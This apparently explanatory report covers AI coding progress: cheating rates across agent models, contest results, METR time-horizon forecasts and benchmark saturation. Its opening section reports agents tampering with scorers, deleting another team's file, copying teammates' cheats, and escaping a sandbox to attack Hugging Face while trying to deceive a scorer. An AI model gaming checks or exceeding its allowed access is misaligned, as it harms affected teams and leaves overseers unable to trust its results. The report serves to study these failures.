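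Cheating is common enough to distort measurements of what models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its test puts agents in 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others from the same test reported in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

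| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

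Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, meant to free up storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to nearby models in the table means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

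The differences between models from the same company suggest that training agents with RL doesn't have to lead to heavy cheating. But even a low rate of cheating can be a problem during training. If a model cheated in 0.8% of attempts, a step as large as Xiaomi's would contain about 200 cheats, and RL would reinforce each one that the checker missed.

Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat,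 34% still cheated. Cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen nothing.

These agents copied each other while working, and their weights did not change, so the experiments provide little evidence about what models learn from RL. They are more relevant to what happens after training, when the thousands of agents that make up a superhuman coder would presumably build on one another's code.

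More capable agents can find more elaborate ways to cheat. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

Developers can at least make cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding and command-line tasks, so that software can check whether an agent used one, without relying on a person or another model. This method can't detect the use of loopholes that nobody planted, which would do the most damage in a training run.

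### Which skills become superhuman first

Greenblatt separates software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources from the rest. The best examples, such as writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program, have an exact specification, run entirely from the command line and don't need new ideas.

When a task is easy to check, the company can use the check as a reward during training, and the agent can use it again while it works. An agent can write a set of tests, improve its program until they pass, add more tests and carry on for days. It will make mistakes, but the tests expose many of them, so they rarely ruin the work. Greenblatt thinks the agent's own checking helps more than the training reward. In this view, tasks that a company can score but the agent can't easily check are much closer to hard-to-check tasks than to easy-to-check ones. If that is right, verifiable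 rewards alone won't make agents as good at a skill as they are at the tasks that are easiest to check.

Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026, publicly available models with a good set-up had a 50% chance of completing easy-to-verify tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. Those tasks are about 20 times as long as the ones the models could complete in METR's collection, some of which call for more judgement. Greenblatt had expected them to be about four times as long. The tasks the models could complete 90% of the time were much shorter.

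These numbers are guesses, but they draw on experiments. Greenblatt gave agents an hour or two of written guidance and two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or beat an existing commercial product in some respects, though the code was poor and parts were missing. On a third task, improving AI research code that was already well optimised, they made only about a week's progress. They kept adjusting details and were bad at choosing which ideas to try.

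The skills most likely to become superhuman first are therefore those whose results can be checked easily and exactly, such as solving contest problems, making programs faster, copying the behaviour of existing software and finding security holes. Software that runs many processes at once and programs built around a difficult algorithm will probably take longer, because they are harder to improve piece by piece. Design and deciding what is worth building would come later still. Greenblatt calls this "taste" and thinks it improves mainly through pretraining or through RL in the same field, and more slowly than agents' general abilities.

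An automated coder would need many of these slower skills. Greenblatt estimates that on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, time horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Even building RL environments may not be easy to verify, because it is hard to tell whether a new environment rewards the right thing. If so, people will have to keep checking the problems that the training loop depends on.

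## Have AI systems beaten the best people in programming contests?

Yes. In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Japan for some of the world's best competitive programmers. In August, Nvidia's Ultra-CC system outscored every contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Four years earlier, the best AI system at programming contests was about as good as the median participant on Codeforces.

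### How the contests differ

IOI contestants work alone for five hours on each of two days, with three problems a day. Each problem is worth 100 points, which the organisers divide among easier and harder versions, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal.

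In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three that share one computer. At the 2025 final, teams had five hours for 12 problems, and a program earned credit only if it passed every test. The team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with less penalty time. If a team solves a problem after 100 minutes and two wrong submissions, its penalty time goes up by 140 minutes, because each wrong submission adds 20.

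AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, splits its finals into two divisions. The algorithm division has problems with exact answers, as the IOI and ICPC do. The heuristic division has a single optimisation problem for which nobody knows the best answer, similar to planning routes for a large fleet of delivery vans. A program's score depends on how good its answers are, so contestants can keep improving their programs until time runs out. They had ten hours in 2025 and two days in 2026.

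### What a Codeforces rating means

Codeforces runs online contests throughout the year and gives each participant a rating, which predicts who will finish higher. If two people have ratings *a* and *b*, the chance that the first finishes above the second is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

According to Codeforces, a participant rated 200 points above another has about a 75% chance of finishing ahead of them, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 90%. The site uses these chances to calculate each participant's expected place, and anyone who finishes above it gains points.

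OpenAI's o3 had an estimated Codeforces rating of 2724 in early 2025, higher than 99.8% of participants, but it would still usually lose to the best competitors. An example on the site includes two of them, with ratings of 3029 and 3503. The model's chance of beating the first would be 1/(1 + 10^(305/400)), or about 15%, and its chance of beating the second would be about 1%.

Ratings for AI systems usually come from simulated contests, so they depend on the researchers' choices. For o3, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes generating 1,162 programs per problem and using a learned scoring function to pick ten to submit. If any of the ten passed, o3 got credit. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, but the scoring function picked at least one of them. Ten programs chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time.

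Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and o3 could work on every problem at once, so OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. This probably made o3's rating lower than one based on its real speed.

### Results from 2022 to 2026

| Contest | AI system | Result | Attempts, time and computing | Same rules as people? |
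|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, 2022 | AlphaCode (DeepMind) | Top 54.3% on average | Up to a million programs per problem, 10 submissions | No, simulated |
| Codeforces, 2023 | AlphaCode 2 (Google DeepMind) | 85th percentile | Up to a million programs per problem, 10 submissions | No, simulated |
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi (OpenAI) | 213 of 600 points, 49th percentile | 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, 50 submissions, 10 hours | Yes |
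| Codeforces, early 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Rating of 2724, 99.8th percentile | 1,162 programs per problem, 10 submissions | No, simulated |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd | 10 hours | Yes |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | 533.29 of 600 points, 6th | 50 submissions per problem, 10 hours | Yes, in an online AI track |
| ICPC final, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems, equal to 1st | 20 submissions in total, 5 hours | Yes, in a separate AI track |
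| ICPC final, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 problems, equal to 2nd | 677 minutes, adding up the times for each problem | Not in the official ranking |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | ALE-Agent (Sakana AI) | 1st, ahead of 804 people | $1,300 of computing | Entered live |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | Two days | Yes, as an exhibition match |
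| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems, 1st | 7 hours, no internet | Yes, as an exhibition match |
| IOI 2026, August | Ultra-CC (Nvidia) | 535.4 of 600 points, above the best human | Up to 1,800 programs and 50 submissions per problem, 10 hours, up to 760 graphics processors | Same limits, but unofficial and unsupervised |
| ICPC 2026 | None yet | The final is now in April 2027 | | |

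In 2025, AI systems could beat the best students in one contest but not in another. At the ICPC final, the winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems and OpenAI's system solved all 12. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that its first answer was correct on 11 problems and that the last problem took nine submissions. The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes of penalty time, which is only used to break ties.

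Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini system solved ten problems and would have come second. The University of Tokyo also solved ten, but CPHOF, a site that records contest results, lists its penalty time as 1,116 minutes, compared with Gemini's 677.

At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), five of the 330 human contestants beat OpenAI's system. The best of them scored 591.23 points, according to Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI used a group of general models instead of training one specially for the contest, as it had the year before.

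GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's system by about 9.5% in the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final. The system had led for most of the ten-hour contest.

### The AtCoder finals of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI easily won both the algorithm and heuristic divisions of a world coding competition, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier, its models had not been good enough to compete in the algorithm division. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but Dębiak said that OpenAI "completely demolished" the human contestants. Dębiak guessed that they would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though this was hard to estimate.

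In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system scored the maximum of 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or E. Given the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, the runner-up must have solved A, B and D.

The system solved problems A, B and C in under an hour but needed about three hours for D, and finished E even later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, as saying that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. He said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little added software that let it use more computing power. Six months earlier, OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems.

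Dębiak noticed that earlier AI systems had found a solution either quickly or not at all, whereas this one kept trying for hours and eventually succeeded. This persistence matters beyond contests because long software projects also require an agent to recover from failed attempts.

This is the strongest result in the table because the system competed live, at an official event, against 12 of the best programmers in the world rather than against students. OpenAI sponsored the event, but that is unlikely to explain a 4,000-point lead on problems with exact tests.

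### How convincing is the IOI result?

Nvidia's IOI win is weaker evidence. After the contest, Ginsburg ran a simpler version of the procedure five times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. At least one of those runs scored below the best human, Xu Qiwen, who scored 498.27.

The choice of problems also seems to have helped Nvidia's system come first in 2026. People found that year's problems harder than the 2025 ones, and the threshold for a gold medal fell from 438.3 points to 361.12. OpenAI's score in 2025 was only two points lower than Nvidia's in 2026, but it was good enough only for sixth place. An earlier version of Ultra-CC scored 502 on the 2025 problems, 89 points below that year's best human.

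Newer models depend less on a favourable set of problems. By 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% on the olympiad problems in Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a public benchmark. About a year earlier, *LiveOIBench* had tested 34 models on olympiad problems, and the best, GPT-5, beat most contestants but not the top medallists. The newer models may have seen some of the *IOI* problems in training, because olympiad problems and their solutions appear online after each contest.

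### Equal time but unequal computing

Nvidia's system had the same ten hours as the students, but it could use 760 graphics processors and write up to 1,800 programs for each problem. Running all the processors for the whole contest would take 7,600 processor-hours, which would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent.

A model does much worse without those extra attempts. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on several IOI problems, with one attempt at each and its reasoning time set to medium. The model scored below the average contestant on all but one problem, where it scored 28.6 points above the average but about 10 points below the gold medallists. These scores reflect the set-up more than the best that GPT-5.5 can do, but they show that it can be misleading to say "the model" beat people when a large search contributed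 to the result.

For forecasting, cost matters more than whether the match was fair. A company choosing between an engineer and an AI doesn't care how many programs the AI throws away, as long as the final one is good and cheap enough. Contest-winning performance already seems to be getting cheaper. Sakana AI spent $1,300 on its win against 804 people, and the two perfect scores on Vals AI's benchmark cost between $5 and $7 per test. The tasks were different, so we can't calculate a rate of decline from these figures.

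### Forecasts and outcomes

In a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that o3 was the 175th best competitive programmer in the world and that an internal model ranked around 50th. He added that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

Altman said OpenAI would "maybe" have the world's top-ranked competitive programmer by the end of 2025, but OpenAI did not show that it had one by then. Its systems came sixth at the IOI and second in AtCoder's heuristic final. They beat every team at the ICPC, but those were student teams. If "number one" means beating the best people in the world at a live contest, OpenAI achieved it in July 2026, about seven months late. Altman's guess was still much better than most company leaders' guesses about AI replacing engineers.

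After winning in 2025, Dębiak said that humanity had prevailed "for now". For 2026, AtCoder's organisers offered an extra 600,000 yen, called the Humanity Prevails Award, to a human who beat OpenAI's system and won a division. Nobody earned it, and the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead.

OpenAI's researchers were a little too optimistic about the system's speed. Minaiev correctly expected it to solve every problem, but it took longer than in tests on earlier contests, where it had typically needed less than an hour. The problems can therefore still get harder, though problem setters may struggle to find ones that a human can solve and an AI cannot.

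Understanding AI predicts that 2026 was probably the last year people had a realistic chance against the top models. The next big test is the ICPC final in Dubai, which the organisers had planned for 15 to 20 November 2026 but now list for 4 to 9 April 2027. Since an AI solved every problem at the last final, a human team may have to win on penalty time.

### Is there a format that people still win?

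There is probably no major programming contest in which the best people can still beat AI systems. AI systems have beaten them at problems with exact answers and at open-ended optimisation, in contests lasting from five hours to two days. Codeforces is less certain, because o3's rating is from early 2025 and was well below those of the best people. But top Codeforces competitors also compete at AtCoder, so it would be surprising if those competitors could still beat the latest systems.

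People might have a better chance in a much longer optimisation contest. If Dębiak is right that they needed only a few more days to match OpenAI's score, they might catch up in one that lasts weeks, provided the AI runs out of improvements first. None of the 2026 results tests this.

### Why contests came before engineering

Contest problems are self-contained, and even a hard one takes a strong human hours rather than months. Dębiak describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as needing a lot of thought but relatively little code, whereas a fairly simple change to a large company's software can depend on knowing how hundreds of files fit together.

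Developers also have decades of old contests to train on. Nvidia took its 22,000 training problems, with tests and correct solutions, from 16 families of competitions and from online platforms. Only about 4,000 of them had tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning, even though contest organisers write tests for every problem. There is no comparable collection of past engineering decisions with scores.

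Exact scoring helps during the contest as well as in training. Nvidia's system submits ten programs, uses their scores to write better ones, and continues for five rounds. On the 2025 IOI problems, this raised Ultra-CC's average score from 343.9 points after the first round to 502 after the fifth. On the ICPC problems, where the judge reveals only whether a program is right or wrong, the average rose from 9.0 problems to 9.6. Ultra-CC had less room to improve on the ICPC problems, but Ginsburg suspects that the less detailed feedback also limited its gains. Engineers get even less feedback than the ICPC judge gives when they decide how to organise a new system.

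## How is the length of tasks that AI can complete used to predict a date?

Task length is easier to turn into a date for superhuman engineering than contest results are, because it can keep increasing after an AI has come first in a contest. METR has estimated time horizons for leading models going back to 2019, and they lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster can extend the line to the length of task that a superhuman coder would have to manage and read off the date. The answers differ by years because forecasters disagree about how steep the line is and how long that task would have to be.

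### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR times people with relevant expertise on software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest tasks amount to looking up a fact, and longer ones include training a classifier. Each task typically has about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight has a length of four hours.

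The AI then attempts each task several times with the same instructions and scorer, and without help. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A better AI has a higher α, and β is how much the left side falls each time the task length doubles. The left side is zero when the AI has an even chance of success, so the 50% horizon is the length that makes the right side zero, 2^(α/β). An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so at the 80% horizon the right side equals ln 4, or 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

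Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of five hours and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 93% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 80% on a one-hour task and 23% on a 20-hour task.

### What a five-hour horizon doesn't mean

The five hours are the time a human would need, not the AI's running time. The 50% success rate partly reflects a mixture of tasks that the AI can nearly always do and tasks that it can hardly ever do. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task. If each attempt were independent, with the chance of success that the curve gives, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Running a failed task again will therefore help less often than one would expect from a 50% success rate.

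The horizon also applies only to tasks like METR's, and it depends on what counts as human time. METR's summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports a much faster trend on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled in under three months. METR suspects that this is partly because the benchmark's time estimates leave out the time needed to get to know the code. That time is a larger share of a short task than of a long one, so omitting it shortens the short tasks proportionally more and makes horizons appear to grow faster.

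### How fast horizons have grown

The original paper found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (TH1.1) revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The table gives doubling times before and after the revision.

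| Models released | Original tasks | TH1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth speeds up in each column, which fits the explanation that reinforcement learning added to the gains from pretraining. The columns differ mostly because METR changed the tasks, though it also re-estimated fewer models. Little of the difference comes from progress in AI. On the new tasks, the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering an old estimate and raising a recent one makes the trend line steeper. The first row hardly changes because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

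METR thinks the new tasks are better overall and probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Even so, a reasonable change to the test shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. In March 2025, METR made the more modest claim that horizons were doubling between one and four times a year, and the rates in the table still roughly fit that range.

Later data show a similar trend. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, an economics paper from October, calculated that the doubling time has been 129 days since 2023. They left out models with horizons above 16 hours, where the estimates are least reliable.

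METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), then introduced TH2, a collection of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The most capable models METR tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

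### Extending the line to a month of work

If the horizon is *h* today and doubles every *D* days, the time until it reaches *H* is

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR first estimated its horizon at 289 minutes and raised this to 320 minutes in TH1.1. Malo and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times as long as the revised horizon. The horizon therefore has to double about five times (log₂ 31.3 = 4.97) to reach a working month. The table shows when that would happen at each of three rates, and what each rate implies for November 2026.

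| Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 90 hours | February 2027 |
| 131 days | About 36 hours | September 2027 |
| 196 days | About 19 hours | July 2028 |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the latest measurement is closest to the 131-day line. The comparison is inexact because the 320 minutes came from the TH1.1 tasks and the week came from TH2. An earlier change of tasks moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and a change that large could easily obscure a difference of a few weeks in the doubling time. But the slowest line is too low by a factor of two, and the fastest is too high by the same factor.

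We can also start from the newest measurement, 40 hours. Reaching 167 hours takes a little over two doublings, which at 3.6 months each gives July 2027, between the first two dates in the table.

METR's early extrapolations were too cautious. In March 2025 it wrote that if the six-year trend lasted another two to four years, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. After 20 months, horizons had reached about a week, though only on the kind of task METR uses. METR had also noted that fitting the line only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved the predicted date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier, and so far this recent trend has predicted progress better than the six-year trend.

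These dates are for a 50% success rate, and an employer would usually want a higher one. In April 2026, no model METR had tested had an 80% horizon above about 1.5 hours, although the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The gap is at least eightfold, or three doublings. If it stays the same size, the 80% horizon will reach one month around the middle of 2028, eleven months after the 50% horizon does.

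### Why large errors matter less than they seem to

Because the growth is exponential, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor only shifts the predicted date. If all of METR's horizons were ten times too long, an AI would need another 3.3 doublings to reach any given length. METR pointed out in 2025 that this would add about two years if horizons double every seven months. It would add about one year if they double every 3.6 months.

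*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), tests this with more realistic errors. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. It also leaves out people who tried and failed. They would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the true human times are probably longer than METR's. Allowing for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of growth at the current pace.

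The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. The times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to be. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

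### Uncertainty at the top of the scale

The measurements are weakest for the newest models, which matter most to a forecast. TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the rest are estimates. Hiring several experts for days at a time is expensive, and some of them will fail to finish the task. Faisal reports that most of the human times in TH2 are also estimates.

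Finding the 50% point on a curve requires failures as well as successes. When an AI solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from just under 3 hours to just over 12. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches one month in January 2028 starting from the low end, or in April 2027 starting from the high end.

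Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and its interval was far wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post about a forecast that looked too low after this model's release, gives an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the 131-day pace. All three lines in the table above pass through it, so the result couldn't show which was right. By then, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated.

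The longer tasks in TH2 partly solve this problem because they are hard enough that the best models can fail them. But a confidence interval can't correct for errors in the estimates of how long those tasks would take a person.

### Is each doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount whenever its human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve:

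ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

The function *f* converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. It can be curved but never decreases, and it is the same for every AI. The curve was fitted to some groups of tasks and tested on others. It predicted better than the straight line by every measure used, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

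The curve is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task in METR's collection is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the flexible curve and METR's line give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

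Their model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's trend is therefore good evidence that AIs are getting steadily better at METR's tasks. The conversion into human hours is less certain, and a forecast of when AIs will reach a one-month horizon depends on it.

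The longest tasks in their data take about 30 hours, and a working month is more than five times as long, so a line drawn through the shorter tasks would not show how difficulty changes with length beyond them. There may be another range in which longer tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI. If month-long tasks mostly involve more of the same work as week-long ones, for example, a modest improvement would take the horizon from a week to a month. But the horizon could stall while AIs kept improving if month-long tasks are much more difficult, perhaps because early design mistakes ruin later work.

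### Tasks that need judgement

Because a program can score METR's tasks, they probably come from the area where AI is improving fastest. METR looked for signs of this in 2025 by comparing its messier tasks with its tidier ones, and found similar trends in both groups, though the results were noisier. If that holds for ordinary engineering, horizons there would be shorter but grow at the same pace, and a tenfold gap would delay the date by about a year. However, the messy tasks were still scored automatically, so we can't learn much from them about work that can't be.

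The November update included a few tasks that need judgement and provide no quick feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored them. The value of such a design depends on whether it would teach researchers something they want to know. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar" on this task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", but also that METR's employees didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That seems a little harsh given the rating for Opus 5.5, but either way the best design was at most barely good enough.

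In another task, the models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

The improvement in evaluation design over a year is real, but nobody can turn it into a doubling time, because the ratings have no fixed distance between them and there are too few tasks to fit a curve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Forecasters therefore have a precise growth rate for the skills that are easiest to check, but only a rough impression of progress in the others.

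The size of the gap in ordinary work is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) says estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the 80% horizon that OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times Google's.

### Which horizon would a superhuman coder have?

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons wouldn't give a date for a superhuman coder (SC). An SC must meet speed and cost requirements, which a time horizon doesn't measure. A time horizon is also an average over a collection of tasks, so an AI could have a very long horizon and still be poor at one specialty the company depends on. The automated coder (AC) milestone has no separate speed requirement, but it covers work that METR's tasks leave out, such as finding out what a colleague wants.

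Forecasters who use the method therefore have to guess a threshold. They might choose a fairly short one if they think that a manager, or another AI, can split most projects into pieces lasting a few weeks, or a long one if they think that the hard part is keeping a huge program coherent for years. They might also raise the threshold because METR's tasks are tidy, reasoning that an AI with a horizon of years on tidy tasks could probably manage months on messy ones.

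Suppose we treat Jurkovic's guess of six weeks and Lifland's of ten years as 50% horizons, and assume the horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. It would reach six weeks, or 240 hours, after 2.6 doublings, around the end of August 2027. It would reach ten years, or about 20,000 hours, after nine doublings, in July 2029. Some forecasting models assume that each doubling will come faster than the last, which would make both dates earlier, the second by much more.

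METR could perhaps check a six-week horizon by paying experts to work on several tasks of that length, but it couldn't check a ten-year horizon this way because experts hired today wouldn't finish until 2036.

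## Did coding benchmarks rise as fast as forecasters expected?

In 2025, forecasters expected AI to solve 85% to 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the most closely watched coding benchmark, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. In 2026, some of the same forecasters underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. Progress seems to have sped up suddenly, but the evidence for that is fairly weak.

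### SWE-bench Verified

Each task gives an agent a real bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The agent has to make the hidden tests that fail because of the bug pass, without breaking anything that already worked. OpenAI released this set of 500 tasks in August 2024 to replace an earlier version in which some tasks were impossible.

In 2023, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench, according to Tevanlinna's *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*. In late 2024, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55% until OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that November, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% a year later.

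By then OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some tests are so narrow that they can reject a correct fix, while others check for things the bug report didn't mention. It also reports that tasks had leaked into training data, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as examples.

Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty. If a model can't solve those honestly, the highest honest score is between 90% and 95%, which makes 96.2% suspiciously high. Lucky guesses on some faulty tasks could explain that score, but so could leaked answers. A passing fix also may not be usable. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes.

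### The tests that replaced it

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public tasks cover four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public tracking to SWE-bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

Replacement benchmarks also become outdated. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, according to Akimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. By October, the benchmark was on version 4.0.

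Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has had to update its FrontierCode benchmark. Maintainers of open-source projects write detailed criteria for whether they would accept a change, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The new version has larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Six leading models scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the previous version. On the new one they range from 23.9% to 45.5%, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 leads on both, but its lead over the lowest-scoring model grew from 7.6 to 21.6 percentage points.

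Leaked answers are less of a problem when the code is private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on code licensed from companies, with tasks such as calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 38.8% of its attempts. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one unusually easy or hard task could change the score by several points.

### The forecasts and the results

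*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by "mid 2025". One of the scenario's authors, in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), said this meant the end of August. The best score by then was 74.5%, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow". Measured from o3's 72%, the score rose 2.5 points in about five months, compared with the predicted 13. But *tdko's Shortform* puts the best score when *AI 2027* came out at about 64%, and measured from there, the score rose about half as much as predicted.

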